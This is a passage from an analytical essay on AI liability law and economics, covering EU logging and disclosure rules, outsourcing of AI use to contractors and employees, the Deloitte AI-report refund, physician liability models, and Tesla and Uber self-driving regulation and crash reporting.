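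Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. If she then asks, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The recitals, or explanatory notes, add that the defendant may have to compile new documents from what it has. The defendant can't refuse just because the evidence contains trade secrets, but the court can protect them, for example by limiting who may read the documents or attend a hearing.

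The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The second situation arises, for example, when a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can rebut these presumptions and the one for technically complex cases described earlier.

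The directive covers AI systems and ordinary products such as kettles, so the liability gap is between products and human services, not between AI and other products. A patient given the wrong dose by a nurse ordinarily has to prove negligence under national law, whereas the manufacturer of defective software that sets the wrong dose is liable without proof of negligence. A hospital that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

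The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew, would have helped claimants in some negligence cases by letting courts order firms that used high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if a firm refused. Because the directive covered only AI, it would also have created the kind of gap between AI and non-AI cases that the product directive mostly avoids.

### A missing log

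Suppose that in 2029 a woman uses a new insulin pump whose AI software sets each dose. She loses consciousness from low blood sugar and suffers lasting injuries, with damages of €400,000. The software may have given too much insulin, or she may have entered a meal that she didn't eat. The law requires the pump to log its sensor readings and doses, but the manufacturer left out this logging to save money.

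Assume that the software is at fault in 30% of such accidents, that a log always reveals the cause, and that the patient's chances without a log are those in the table.

| Situation | Chance that the patient wins | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| The pump keeps a log | 30% | €120,000 |
| No log, and she must prove the defect | 10% | €40,000 |
| No log, and the court presumes a defect | 80% | €320,000 |

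Leaving out the log saves the manufacturer €80,000 per claim if there is no presumption. Under the presumption, leaving it out costs an extra €200,000, because the manufacturer has to disprove the defect without its best evidence. Only a manufacturer whose software was at fault in more than 80% of accidents would still prefer to have no log.

The patient's chance of winning could be lower than 80%. A missing log doesn't cause an overdose, so the court would have to decide which defect to presume before it could presume that the defect caused her injury. National courts may differ on this. Jones Day reports that Sweden reads the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, although the directive formally leaves it with the claimant.

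A manufacturer might also escape the presumption by deleting a log lawfully. A patient has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. If the pump recorded everything and the manufacturer deleted the log after seven months, the pump met the logging requirement and the manufacturer has no log to disclose. The patient might then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, which requires her to show that a defect is likely. She could have a similar problem if a hospital held the log and she sued only the manufacturer, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

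### Whether firms will keep better logs or use less AI

If the manufacturer sells 100,000 pumps and ten of them lead to claims like this one, its expected liability is €12 per pump with logs and €32 without them. Logging is worthwhile if it costs less than €20 per pump. If it costs €5, the manufacturer would give up the AI feature only if it added less than €17 to the profit on each pump, assuming that a pump without AI would lead to no such claims. On these numbers, the manufacturer is more likely to improve its logs than to drop any feature that customers value much.

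There is no evidence yet of what firms will do, since the directive doesn't apply until next week. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to keep detailed, centralised and accessible documentation to respond to disclosure requests and rebut claims of a defect. This contrasts with the American warning to hospitals about keeping too many records. Both sets of lawyers seem to be responding sensibly to the rules their clients face, though manufacturers and hospitals have different records to worry about.

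The AI Act's logging duty applies only to high-risk AI, so a manufacturer may instead replace the AI with a fixed formula, or claim that its software was never AI. The product directive would still cover the pump, but the AI Act would no longer require a log.

How long a firm keeps its logs is some evidence of its motives. A manufacturer that expects its logs to help in court should want to keep them for at least as long as patients can sue. One that deletes them as soon as the six months are up probably expects them to do more harm than good, although European data protection law also discourages firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

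## Moving AI use to vendors, contractors and employees

A firm that lets someone else run the AI has no logs of its own to keep or delete. The employer in the running example could cancel its scoring software and pay a recruitment agency that uses the same software to pick fifty names. It would keep most of the software's benefit and could truthfully write that it does not license an AI hiring tool.

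An employer gains from moving the work to an agency only if the agency expects to bear less than the full liability gap. An agency that takes on the whole gap and can afford to pay will add the expected cost to its fee. In the model, the gap is $60,000, so the fee rises by $60,000 and the employer gains nothing. If the agency expects to bear only $15,000, the two firms can share the remaining $45,000. The agency might expect to bear less because the law doesn't cover it, because outsiders are unlikely to discover its software, or because it has too little money to be worth suing.

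The employer must also shed its own liability, but if the rule defines AI use broadly, an employer that acts on an agency's AI ranking may still be "using" AI. Contracts can shift the cost again through an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, although Colorado's new law restricts these clauses.

### Not asking how the work is done

A recruiting agency may contract to provide a shortlist without specifying how it will produce one. An employer that doesn't ask is much like an owner who never tests a house for lead paint. The agency may also prefer silence, because a client paying for recruiters' judgment could demand a lower price if it learned that software did the work.

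In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department put the 237-page report on its website in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, told journalists that the report was full of fabricated references. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

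Deloitte disclosed its use of AI only in the corrected version, released that October. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the new methodology section, which describes a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, "licensed by DEWR and hosted on DEWR's Azure tenancy". DEWR is the department that was Deloitte's client, so the client was hosting software that Deloitte hadn't mentioned in the original report. The government's Finance Department learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

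Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the price. CFO Dive reports that the employment department kept the substance of the review. The refund is weak evidence of the penalty for hiding AI use, because Deloitte had delivered a faulty report. If the references had been correct, probably nobody would have asked how Deloitte wrote it.

Fear of extra liability is a poor explanation for Deloitte's silence, because a consultant is responsible for false references whether an employee or a chatbot invented them. Deloitte may have worried that the client would expect a discount, or its staff may not have thought the tool worth mentioning. It is unclear whether the contract required disclosure, so the silence may not count as concealment in the sense used here. Deloitte's later statement about its AI use is harder to excuse. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025), the employment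 department rebuked the firm for claiming that it had admitted using AI, and Deloitte corrected the claim.

The larger loss for Deloitte could be future work. In December 2025, the Finance Department was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes two clauses that the government also planned to add to its standard contracts. One makes consultants fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used", which makes liability technology-neutral by contract. The other requires transparency about the use of generative AI in government work. Together they give a contractor little legal reason to hide its use of AI, though it may still fear that disclosure will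 lower its fee.

Such clauses work only if officials put them in the contract. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which publishes a separate AI contract template for Australian government buyers, tells them to choose clauses that suit the purchase and marks some as optional. The law firm Mallesons warns in *The DTA's model AI clauses* that one clause requires a supplier to provide records only while it is using AI to deliver the service. A buyer that discovers a problem a year after that use ends may have no right to the records under that clause. The ban on prohibited AI systems is broader, covering subcontractors and the rest of the supply chain.

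### Contractors that can't pay

A contractor with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because a court can take only $30,000. Economists call such a party "judgment proof".

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and $20,000 of testing would halve that chance. A large firm that ran the system and was strictly liable for the harm would do the testing, since it would save $50,000 in expected damages. A contractor with $100,000 in assets would save only $5,000, so it would skip the tests.

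The large firm's expected cost is $70,000, including the tests and the remaining risk, while the contractor's is $10,000. If the client escapes liability by hiring the contractor, the two can share the $60,000 saved. But the expected harm to other people doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, of which the victims can expect to recover only $10,000.

Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. In this example, a strictly liable contractor tests only if it has more than $400,000, because testing removes half of its risk. Under negligence, if a court would treat testing as sufficient care, testing removes all of the contractor's liability and is worthwhile if the contractor has more than $200,000.

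Insurance could cover losses that a poor contractor can't pay, but the contractor has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as Texas did for oil and gas firms in 2001, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business*. But insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies, which could make the necessary cover hard to find.

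In a well-known case from the chemical industry, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. The plant illegally discharged Kepone into the James River, and Kepone dust covered the factory floor. According to Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), the US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32, and the company never paid.

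### Did liability create more small firms?

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) tested whether such arrangements were common. It studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, a delay that gives a company time to move its assets or close before anyone sues. A related chapter by Ringleb and Wiggins traces the incentive to a change in liability rules in the early 1970s.

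Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to compare the entry of small firms into different American industries between 1967 and 1980. They measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens. After liability to workers rose, small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a higher rate. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes the association as strong. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies had been handing their most dangerous tasks to small ones.

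The regression doesn't measure those transfers directly, and Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that it doesn't separate independent firms from subsidiaries of larger ones. Van 't Veld and colleagues offer another explanation. A small firm that can go bankrupt after an accident has lower expected costs than a rich competitor, so higher liability can attract small firms even if no large company outsources anything. They think this complements the outsourcing explanation, because a later study of the same data found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries had become less integrated.

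Research on toxic spills gives mixed support to the idea that strict liability leads firms to shift risky work to smaller companies. Alberini and Austin studied spills reported between 1987 and 1995, when the number of US states with strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste rose from 27 to 40. Their 1999 paper found evidence consistent with firms delegating risky production to smaller companies, and called the tendency widespread. In the abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they conclude more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow in response to strict liability.

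Oil shipping provides mixed evidence on whether liability leads companies to shift risky work to others. After a 1990 US law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, one Texas trader offered to take on refiners' liability by owning their oil during the voyage, for at least 10 cents a barrel, or $100,000 on a cargo of a million barrels. Van ’t Veld and colleagues also report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, but much of that increase could have come before the law.

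But *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) finds that the oil industry contracted out less after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill led to greater liability. The paper's explanation is that a nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care, and the resulting accidents can cost the client more than it saves by contracting out. In the earlier example, contracting out saves money only if the client has less than a two-thirds chance of having to pay the $900,000 that the contractor can't.

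These findings may be compatible, because an owner that puts each tanker in a separate company limits its losses from any one accident but still controls the crew and maintenance, while an owner that hires an outsider gives up that control. Having control doesn't guarantee that an owner will take care, though. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019) studied *Bestfoods*, a US Supreme Court decision that protected some parent companies from paying for their subsidiaries' pollution. Over the next five years, ground emissions from the affected plants rose by about 5% to 9% relative to plants in districts where parents already had that protection.

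AI differs from these industries partly because a wrong diagnosis or a biased rejection usually does its harm sooner than a carcinogen, so a vendor has less time to shut down before claims arrive. The vendor may also be richer than its customer, as when a small clinic uses a model from Google. And many AI companies are young and small for reasons unrelated to liability. A better test would compare uses that an AI liability rule covers with similar uses that it doesn't. If poorly funded vendors took over the covered work much faster, that would suggest firms were moving it to avoid liability.

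### Employees who use their own accounts

An employer can also benefit from AI it never bought. A recruiter might paste applications into a personal chatbot account and ask for the ten best. The work goes faster, but the employer has no software contract and probably no record of the output. Its managers might truthfully tell a regulator that they know of no AI use.

Moving AI use to employees gives the employer only limited protection. Under ordinary tort law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it didn't approve the method. The employer benefits mainly because outsiders are less likely to discover the AI use. It may also avoid duties that apply only to tools it has adopted or knows about, depending on how the rule is worded.

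The recruiter's reasons for secrecy can differ from the employer's. The studies of workers described earlier suggest that fear of being judged can be enough to make people hide AI use, even without a liability rule. A recruiter may also want credit for the work, fear looking replaceable, or know that company policy forbids the tool. Some workers use AI against their employer's interests. A firm gains nothing when its accountants cheat on an exam, and Bloomberg Law reports that Australian officials were asking about the role of AI in such cheating at KPMG, another large accounting firm.

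A high rate of hidden AI use among employees is weak evidence that their employers are avoiding liability. The employer's own conduct is better evidence. An employer that wants to know whether its staff use AI can check its network traffic, ask them without threatening punishment, and provide an approved tool. If an employer bans AI, doubles the number of applications each recruiter must review, and never checks how recruiters handle the extra work, it is probably content not to know. It could also be careless or trying to save money on software.

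If employees switch to an approved tool as soon as they have one, they were probably secretive mainly because they had no permitted alternative. If they keep using personal accounts, they are more likely to be hiding AI use from their managers. Neither result would show the employer's motive.

### When the user wants to blame the AI

If the developer has to pay for AI errors, a user who has made a mistake wants to show that the AI recommended it, rather than hide the AI's involvement. Microsoft created a similar incentive when it promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material that its AI had generated. A customer facing such a claim would want to prove that the material came from Microsoft's AI.

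*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models how this affects an expert, such as a physician choosing between a safe treatment and a risky operation. The AI's recommendations are sometimes reliable and sometimes only guesses. The physician can spend resources to check a recommendation, which catches some of the guesses, and loses reputation if a patient is harmed. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the physician can't observe the investment.

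Suppose the AI recommends 100 operations. Sixty are sound, 20 are guesses that happen to be right and 20 are guesses that are wrong. The physician earns $10,000 per operation. Each wrong operation does $60,000 of harm to the patient and $24,000 of harm to the physician's reputation. Checking costs the physician $2,000 per recommendation and catches 80% of both the right and the wrong guesses, leaving 64 good operations and 4 bad ones. The table gives the physician's total gain, in thousands of dollars, before paying for the software.

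| Who pays for harm to patients | Physician doesn't check | Physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | −680 | 144 |
| The developer | 520 | 384 |

If the physician is liable for the harm, she uses the AI and checks its output. If the developer is liable, she stops checking, because catching errors now mostly saves the developer money. The developer then expects to owe 1,200 for 20 harmed patients, but the physician would pay at most 520 for the software, so the developer doesn't sell it, even though using the AI was worthwhile when the physician was liable.

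De Chiara and colleagues also find that developer liability can reduce adoption, but they emphasise reputation: a physician who knows she won't check may avoid the AI for fear that a bad outcome will damage hers. This can't explain lower adoption if the price and accuracy stay the same, because a physician who no longer pays for harm could keep checking as before and be better off. The price of the software is a more convincing explanation.

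Physician liability has a different weakness in this model, which is that the developer invests nothing in accuracy. Buyers can't see the investment, so the developer can't charge more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for errors either. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable is desirable only where getting people to check the output is important. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, making the developer liable is better.

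They also consider making the developer liable only if the user checked. In the example, the physician would then check and gain 384, while the developer would owe 240, so the two could agree on a price. A court would need to know whether she had really checked, the same difficulty regulators have with nominal reviewers. But she would have good reason to record both the AI's recommendation and her own check, whereas many radiologists discarded their software's marks.

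Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, study a rule that makes only the user liable. It comes from US health care law, which requires providers to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by the clinical software they use. In the model, an algorithm may be less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, and improving it for them costs the developer more. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation for one of these patients is liable, unless the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups. The developer earns a fee each time a physician uses the algorithm.

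Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 to a patient, using the AI has a net cost of 5, and the AI is right 80% of the time for the disadvantaged group. Without liability, the physician consults the AI whenever she is less than 75% sure of her own choice. If each AI error also costs her 50 in liability, using the AI adds an expected cost of 10 per patient, and she consults it only when she is less than 65% sure. If her confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, her AI use for these patients falls from 50% of cases to 30%.

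The developer loses two fifths of its fees from this group, which gives it a reason to improve the software. If it raises accuracy to the 85% that the other group already gets, the extra liability disappears and the physician consults the AI in 60% of cases. Luan and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model, where use for disadvantaged patients first falls and then rises as liability increases. Simply requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the developer may meet the requirement largely by making the software worse for the advantaged group.

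The two models give different results on whether user liability can improve AI because they rest on different assumptions about what users know. Luan and colleagues assume that physicians can see how accurate the software is, so better software gets more use, while De Chiara and colleagues assume that users can't see this. Independent accuracy tests would therefore make user liability more effective at improving AI.

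In both models, everyone knows whether the physician used AI. If she could misreport this, then under developer liability she might make her own decision, run the software after something went wrong, and claim she had followed its advice. Reliable timestamps would make this harder. Under user liability, she might consult the AI and leave it out of the patient's record. The developer would still collect its fee for each use and would have less reason to make the software more accurate for the patients it serves badly.

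## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

A car maker can leave responsibility with its customer by requiring the customer to watch the road while software steers. The customer is then still the driver, and the driver usually pays after a crash. If the software does all the driving, the maker is the more obvious party to sue. California has regulated self-driving cars since 2014, which gives a longer record than any of the hiring laws does of how firms behave when their duties depend on what a machine is called.

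### The levels of automation

Regulators use a scale from SAE, an engineering society. The table follows the definitions in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers, or brakes and accelerates, but not both at once | Drive, with help |
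| 2 | Does both at once in some circumstances | Stay fully and continuously engaged |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Be ready to take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Nothing, in those circumstances |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving.

Suppose a driver is reading email on the motorway when the car hits a stopped truck. In a Level 2 car, he should have been watching the road. In a Level 3 car, he was doing what the maker had told him he could do, unless the car had already signalled him to take over. Even if the software made the same mistake in both cars, the Level 3 driver has a much stronger argument that the maker should pay.

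The levels describe how the driver and the software divide the work of driving, not how well the software drives. A system stays at Level 2 as long as the driver must supervise it, however much the maker improves it. Makers therefore largely choose their systems' level. An employer does something similar when it adds a nominal reviewer to its hiring software, although the reviewer in a car is an unpaid customer.

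In a letter to Tesla, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2021) noted that state regulations require a permit for systems at Level 3 or higher. The state's utilities commission (CPUC), which licenses ride services, quotes a legal definition of autonomous vehicles that covers cars able to drive themselves without anyone actively controlling or monitoring them. A car can have that ability even while someone is monitoring it, and Uber's trouble began over this point.

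### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state testing permit. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies, including Google, Ford and Tesla, already held one. California's DMV ordered Uber to stop the same day, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

Uber replied that it didn't need a permit. Each car carried a driver and an engineer, who took over in places such as construction zones and pedestrian crossings, so the cars couldn't yet drive without monitoring. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* reports that Uber called the cars "self-driving" but not "autonomous".

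This reading fits the words of the definition but would have left the permit with almost no purpose. The basic permit that Tesla holds allows testing only with a person in the driver's seat, and nobody would need it if that person's presence meant the car didn't meet the definition.

A week after the launch, the state revoked the registrations of 16 of Uber's cars. According to KQED, the stated reason was that Uber hadn't properly marked them as test vehicles, so the DMV got them off the road without a court ruling on what "autonomous" meant. The DMV also offered to speed up a permit application, which could have taken as little as three days. Uber stopped the tests and said it was considering where else to send the cars. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*, notes that the company had been testing in Pittsburgh since September without regulatory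 problems.

The reporting rules explain why Uber fought the permit requirement better than the small fee and three-day wait do. Permit holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a driver took manual control, and these reports became public. Uber had complained about exactly this, and rivals and journalists could have used the figures to see how far behind it was. Liability is a weaker explanation, because Uber would probably have owed much the same damages with or without a permit if one of its cars had injured someone. Uber had also announced the launch and argued its case in public, so it wasn't concealing anything.

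On the first day, a bystander filmed one of the cars running a red light. Uber blamed the human driver and suspended him. The company may have been right, but only it had the records to show whether the driver or the software was in control.

### What Tesla told California

Unlike Uber, Tesla had a permit but hardly used it. Aaj News' *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026), a Reuters report, found that Tesla had logged 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016 and none since 2019. The 2019 total was about 12 miles, which Electrek says Tesla drove to film a demonstration. Permit holders together covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026).

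Meanwhile, Tesla's customers and staff were using its software on city streets. By March 2021, the 824 cars in a pilot had driven more than 153,000 miles, according to a memo the California DMV released. None of these miles counted as autonomous testing, because Tesla classified the feature as Level 2. Carscoops reports that Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams told the DMV in December 2020 that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving Capability was autonomous. In a passage quoted by The Deep Dive, he also wrote that Tesla expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system, so the final version would also be Level 2.

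There is good evidence that the classification was technically correct. In November 2020, Tesla said the software couldn't recognise or respond to things such as emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* describes how DMV officials watched demonstrations, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and agreed that the system was Level 2.

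Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had however tweeted that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021. When officials asked about this prediction on the March 2021 call recorded in the memo, Tesla's CJ Moore answered that the tweet did not match "engineering reality". Moore said the cars would have to go one or two million miles between driver interactions to reach a higher level.

California required a permit for Uber's cars but not for Tesla's, although both needed a human in construction zones. The likely reason is that Uber was openly developing a driverless car, while Tesla said that its city-streets feature would remain an aid to drivers. Under the federal crash-reporting order, a prototype counts as automated driving if its maker intends the mature version to be automated. Under a test like that, Musk's promises would be evidence against Tesla's classification. Tesla could reconcile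 them with Williams's letter only by treating the feature in the pilot as a different product from the one Musk was promising.

Tesla avoided some legal duties by staying at Level 2, whether or not that was its reason for doing so. It tracked each time the software failed or someone switched it off, but it didn't have to publish these events. Moore called them "disengagements", the DMV's own word for what permit holders must report.

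But technical limits explain Tesla's lack of logged miles better than fear of liability does. Staying at Level 2 had a disadvantage, because under rules the DMV proposed, a company would need 50,000 logged miles in California before it could apply to test without a safety driver. Much of Tesla's market value depends on investors' belief in a robotaxi business, so it would have had strong reasons to start logging miles if it had working driverless cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not".

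### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla emphasized its automation in advertisements, so the disclosure penalty can't explain the gap between its marketing and its filings. Its statements to customers were misleading, but its filings were broadly accurate, so the case looks more like the exaggerated AI claims that American authorities have prosecuted elsewhere than like hidden AI.

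From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023. Tesla answered that the department had known about the product names since 2014 and 2016, and that free speech protected them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The administrative law judge was not persuaded. According to Electrek (2026), the ruling placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

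The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the department adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla, which had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

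Tesla therefore used the names for years, and the only consequence was that it had to give them up. It is also suing to overturn the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* dates the complaint to 13 February 2026, around the time Tesla complied. One plausible reason for the suit is that an official finding of false advertising helps buyers who sue. In October 2026, a federal appeals court stopped those buyers from suing as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Few people will sue a car company on their own over the price of a software option.

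Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area is stronger evidence of a firm using a category to limit its duties. Tesla called it a "robotaxi" service when it started in July 2025, but each car has a human driver using the Level 2 software. In the utilities commission's review of its rules for autonomous vehicles, Tesla argued that such cars should stay outside the rules, but it also opposed a ban on calling them "self-driving" (Electrek, 2025). Waymo, a competitor that runs cars with no driver, wanted Level 2 services to file the same quarterly reports as autonomous taxis, which Tesla called burdensome (Electrek, 2025).

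Tesla (2026) also opposed requiring drivers to get a passenger's consent before they switch the software on. It argued that at Level 2 the driver decides when to use the system, so a consent rule would be "antithetical" to how Level 2 works. That doesn't really follow, because a driver can be in charge of the car and still ask for consent. However, Tesla told the commission that customers learn before the ride that the car will use Level 2 software, so it isn't hiding the software from them.

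Tesla's use of the driver-assistance category is at most lawful relabelling, and even that may be too strong, because the human drivers do have to drive. Tesla wants to be known for self-driving while filing the paperwork for driver assistance. This mainly reduces the reporting it has to do, and Waymo would have commercial reasons to want its rival to do that reporting even if passengers gained nothing.

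### The federal crash-reporting order

California's rules gave firms a reason to stay below Level 3. NHTSA's reporting order, first issued in June 2021, is harder to avoid because it also covers Level 2. It applies to a long list of named car makers, software developers and operators. A company that doesn't report fully and truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

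A company must report a crash on a public road if the harm was serious enough and the driver-assistance or self-driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without that window, a system could hand back control one second before impact, and its maker could truthfully say that a human was driving. A driver given control more than 30 seconds before the crash would have had a fair chance to take over, since a car traveling at 62 miles per hour covers about half a mile in that time.

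The software may also disengage just before a crash because it can't handle the situation. With a fixed window, NHTSA doesn't have to decide whether a disengagement was innocent. The rule will cover some crashes in which the driver had switched the system off 20 seconds earlier for unrelated reasons, but this does little harm because a report is not a finding of fault.

NHTSA closed a related gap by defining "engaged" to include attempts to switch the system on that the car rejected or aborted. It had already revised the definition once in 2023, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). A news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified the crash. Still, a maker whose cars send it crash data will learn of more crashes than one whose cars don't,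 so a low count may only mean that a maker collects little data.

The current version of NHTSA's reporting rule took effect on 16 June 2025. It gives companies five days to report a serious crash, whereas they previously had to file one report within one day and another within ten. The earlier rule, described in a supporting statement by NHTSA (2021), also required companies to report a crash if a vehicle was towed away, whatever the level of automation. Towing alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, though it still does for automated driving.

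| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or a trip to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Someone on foot or on a bicycle is hit | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag opens | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle is towed, with none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| $3,000 of damage and no tow | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

NHTSA explains in its 2026 request to keep collecting the reports that the change was meant to cut paperwork and concentrate on crashes that matter for safety. That is a reasonable aim, but the change also made it more advantageous to classify a system as Level 2. Suppose a car drifts into a motorway barrier and can't be driven away, but nobody is hurt and no air bag opens. The regulator hears about the crash within the week if the system is Level 3, but may never hear about it if the system is Level 2.

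NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving "and vice versa". Mistakes in both directions suggest confusion more than strategy, because a company that wanted to report less would have had no reason to label a Level 2 system as automated driving.

### What companies may keep out of public view

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. The company must mark the words it wants withheld from the narrative and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse. The agency reads the full text either way, so redaction hides information only from competitors, journalists and the lawyers of injured people.

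A software version or a description of how the system reacted could help a competitor, so trade secrecy is a plausible reason for redaction. But the three items are also the ones a plaintiff would most want. If a car was outside the conditions its system was designed for, her lawyer will ask why the manufacturer let the system run.

Redaction patterns in crash reports could help show whether a company is protecting trade secrets or guarding against lawsuits. If the same software was running, a company protecting trade secrets should redact the report of a scraped bumper as heavily as the report of a death. If it redacts much more when somebody was badly hurt, it is probably concerned about lawsuits.

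### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. While he was bending to look for his dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving its Level 2 system, even though the driver admitted he wasn't watching the road. Tesla would have owed nothing if the Level 2 label alone determined who was liable. The jury awarded $242.57 million against the company, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The remaining $42.57 million, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, implies that the jury put the victims' total losses at about $129 million. If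 the same driver had dropped his phone in a car without driver assistance, its maker would almost certainly have paid none of these damages.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. They also objected to the name "Autopilot". Tesla had called the system driver assistance in letters to regulators, but that didn't protect it from a jury that heard the name it used in its advertisements.

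The parties also fought over the car's data. Tesla repeatedly denied having certain crash data until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there. Marquette's analysis mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data its cars would normally keep.

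Tesla's denials about the missing data favoured the company, and they ended only because somebody paid an expert to check. The denials may have been honest, since a large company can lose track of a file, and the verdict doesn't show how much of the punitive award, if any, was for the missing data. Lawyers will pay for an expert when a young woman has died and the claim is worth many millions, but not when a crash causes only minor damage. A maker's false denial about a small crash would therefore probably stand, whether it was honest or not.

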